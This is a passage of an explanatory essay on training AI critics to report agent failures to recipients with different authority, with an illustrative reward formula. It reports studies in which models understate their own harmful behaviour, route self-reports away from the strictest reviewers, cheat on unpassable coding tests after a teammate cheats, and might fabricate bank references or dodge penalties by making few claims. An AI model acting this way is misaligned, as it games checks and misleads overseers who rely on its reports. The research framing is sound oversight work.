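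A later post on the OpenAI Alignment Blog describes "self-incrimination", which trains agents to make their misbehaviour visible. The researchers compared it with training a model to ignore malicious instructions, which also cut the model's compliance with harmless system instructions from 97% to 4%. Self-incrimination training avoided this problem because it isn't meant to change the model's other behaviour.

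Without such training, models are unreliable at describing their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine kinds of test. The predictions had almost no correlation with what the models did (r = 0.04), and understated harmful behaviour compared with answers about AI agents in general. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action as safer when they believe they took it. The bias was weaker for actions that another model had produced, which is a reason to have a separate model write the report.

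The choice of recipient can also affect whether a model reports at all. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could report their own misbehaviour to an AI monitor or to human reviewers of differing strictness. Even when their instructions required or rewarded reporting, they sent fewer reports to stricter reviewers and almost none to the lead reviewer, who was the strictest. In an organisation where the strictest reviewer also has the most authority, findings would tend to go to the people least able to act on them. A fixed rule for routing reports would avoid this better than letting the model choose the recipient.

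Much less is known about whether models report candidly on one another. METR found no agent that alerted a human to the attack on Hugging Face, and its own analysis agents tended to excuse the agents they were reading about. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes a related controlled experiment in which 420 teams of three agents were given coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. A scripted teammate then posted in the team chat that it had cheated, posted that it had left the test failing and explained this in its report, or posted nothing.

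Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after a teammate admitted cheating, 62.9% when the teammate said nothing and 55.7% after the honest message. The messages affected only models without a settled habit. One candid report can apparently make other agents somewhat more honest. A developer could adapt the set-up to train agents to be candid about others, by rewarding final reports that accurately mention what the teammate admitted.

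### An illustrative reward for several recipients

No published work appears to train models to write reports for recipients with different authority. The critics described so far each write for one kind of actor, and that actor can make any change the task allows. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) comes closer. It generates failure reports for both technical and non-technical readers, and asked ten people of each kind to propose fixes, which experts then graded. But it designs one document for both audiences, and it does not use the results to train the system that writes it.

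The following reward is therefore only an illustration, which nobody has tested. For one report to one recipient, it is

R = G − c × T − λ × F

G is the share of held-out cases that the agent handles properly after the recipient's change, minus the share it handled properly before. The recipient may make only changes within their authority. In training, a model would stand in for the recipient, and the software around it would block any change outside that authority. T is the reading time in minutes, F is the number of false claims in the report, and c and λ set how much T and F reduce the reward. With several recipients, the total reward is the sum of their individual rewards.

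Suppose c is 0.005 and λ is 0.05, so ten minutes of reading or one false claim cancels a gain of five percentage points. An overseer has written two reports on the bookkeeping agent. The tool report takes three minutes to read and proposes rejecting "paid" when there is no bank reference. The training report takes twelve minutes and proposes changing the graders. It also wrongly states that clearer instructions made no difference, when they cut the number of runs with false entries from 14 to 9 out of 40. All the scores in the table are invented.

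| Report | Recipient | G | Reading cost | False claims | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Engineer | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.285 |
| Tool | Training team | 0 | 0.015 | 0 | −0.015 |
| Training | Engineer | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Training | Training team | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The training team cannot change the wholesaler's tool, so the tool report only takes up their time. The engineer cannot retrain the model but gets a small gain from the training report by rewording an error message. Sending the tool report to both recipients scores 0.27, sending the training report to both scores 0.03, and sending each recipient the matching report scores 0.375. If the stand-in for the engineer were allowed to retrain the model, the training report would score as well with the engineer as with the training team, and the critic would never learn which recipient can change what.

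A real version should give more weight to fixes that help more people, such as a change to training, which reaches more customers than a change to one tool. It should also subtract the gain the same recipient achieves from the trajectory alone. Otherwise, the critic would earn credit for problems the recipient would have solved anyway, much as a count of updated websites overstates the effect of security notices.

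Penalizing false claims requires a way to check them. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model diagnose its own completed runs and accepts an error only if the diagnosis quotes the step where it occurred. This catches invented evidence but not bad reasoning, because a wrong diagnosis can still include a real quotation. Each accepted error lowers the reward for the faulty step, so the method excludes the diagnosis text from reinforcement learning to prevent the model from learning to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors.

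A very large penalty for false claims would have a similar effect on a separate critic, which could avoid the penalty by making hardly any claims. Training should therefore penalize a claim only lightly if the report labels it as a suspicion, unless the stated confidence is far too high or too low.

### Objections to this reward

A critic could do the repair itself and paste it into the report, which Gandhi and colleagues call "backseat driving". When they let Claude Opus 4.6 include concrete commands and code in its critiques, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from them in 23 of 50 tasks. When the critiques gave only general guidance, this happened in one task. The agent also solved more tasks with the detailed critiques, 32 compared with 22.

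Copying a correct repair is fine for someone who needs a working tool, and Bruno and colleagues found that suggested fixes help repair agents. The reward just has to rule out repairs that work only on cases the critic has already seen, so the critic should have no access to the held-out ledgers or their answers. Still, this does not settle who is in control, because an engineer who pastes in code without understanding it in effect lets the critic act with the engineer's permissions. A second engineer's review would help, but the reward does not measure whether anyone reviewed the code.

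**The fix could hide the problem.** Once the tool rejects "paid" without a bank reference, the agent might invent one. A test that looked only for empty references would then find none, even though the problem remained. Google's accidental penalty also hid the evidence of a problem without fixing it.

The test should therefore rely on the bank's own list of payments, which neither the agent nor the fix can alter. The reward should also account for any new damage the fix causes. Xu and colleagues give credit for an edit only if it repairs something without breaking anything that worked before.

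Better tests would also help, and models can learn to write them. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write a test from a bug report. The model gets no reward unless the test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code. If the test meets both conditions, the reward rises with how well it separates correct repairs from incorrect ones. A training team could add cosmetic repairs to the incorrect ones to teach the model to write tests that expose them. A critic that trains against the same tests for long enough may still find a weakness in them, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

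**A model is a poor stand-in for a person.** A model reads every report it receives, whereas most website owners never opened theirs. It has no competing deadlines, no customers who might complain and no reason to argue that the problem belongs to another team. It may also benefit from different information. Repair agents, for example, gained more from scripts than from readable descriptions. A critic trained only with models as readers could therefore learn to write reports that busy engineers wouldn't finish.

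The available evidence on whether critics can help recipients they did not train with comes from other models. Gandhi and colleagues' critics learned from the runs of two coding agents and also helped other agents, but nobody tested their critiques on human programmers. Still, people cannot provide enough feedback for critics to learn only from the fixes people make. A workable compromise would be to train critics on model stand-ins and regularly send people a random sample of real findings in two versions, one scored higher by the stand-ins. If people do not fix more problems with the higher-scoring version, the company should stop relying on the stand-ins. It could also base the training penalty for reading effort on how long real recipients take and when they give up.

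This check would be slow, because a company would need many findings to detect anything but a large difference. The company would also need to check the stand-ins separately for engineers, product teams and clerks, because a stand-in that predicts one group well may predict another poorly.

**Fixes to training take too long to test.** Training one RCO critic took 160,000 revisions. An engineer's change to a tool can be tested in minutes, so a similar number of trials is at least conceivable, but nobody can retrain a large model that many times to see which reports were useful.

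Small training runs could stand in for large ones. In *AI Training Manager* (2026), a model watches small training runs and corrects them as they proceed. On a simulated robot arm, it recovered both when the arm moved unsafely and when the arm was too cautious to make progress. *SENTINEL* (2026) uses a model to identify root causes in customer-service agents' failed conversations, such as breaking company policy or never making a required change, and uses these findings in the agents' reinforcement learning. Methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found on small models also worked on somewhat larger ones, but this is only moderately reassuring because frontier models are much larger still.

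Written critiques can also improve a model while it trains. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that gives each agent run a score and a written critique. On a test of research questions, an agent trained only on whether its answers were correct got 34.0% right. Adding the critic's scores to the reward raised this to 36.9%. Also adding the critiques, so that the agent practised revising its work, raised it to 43.7%. The critic learned from another model's judgements rather than from the agent's later improvement, so this result supports using critiques in training but doesn't test the proposed reward.

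A faster option is to reward the report for a prediction that the recipient can check before retraining. The training team's report on the bookkeeping agent says some tasks may reward a closed month without comparing it with the source records, and it suggests rescoring a sample of high-reward runs, which takes hours instead of weeks. If the rescoring finds false entries in those runs, that supports the diagnosis, although the proposed change might still fail. The critic could receive part of its reward at that point and the rest from the few findings that lead to a full training run.
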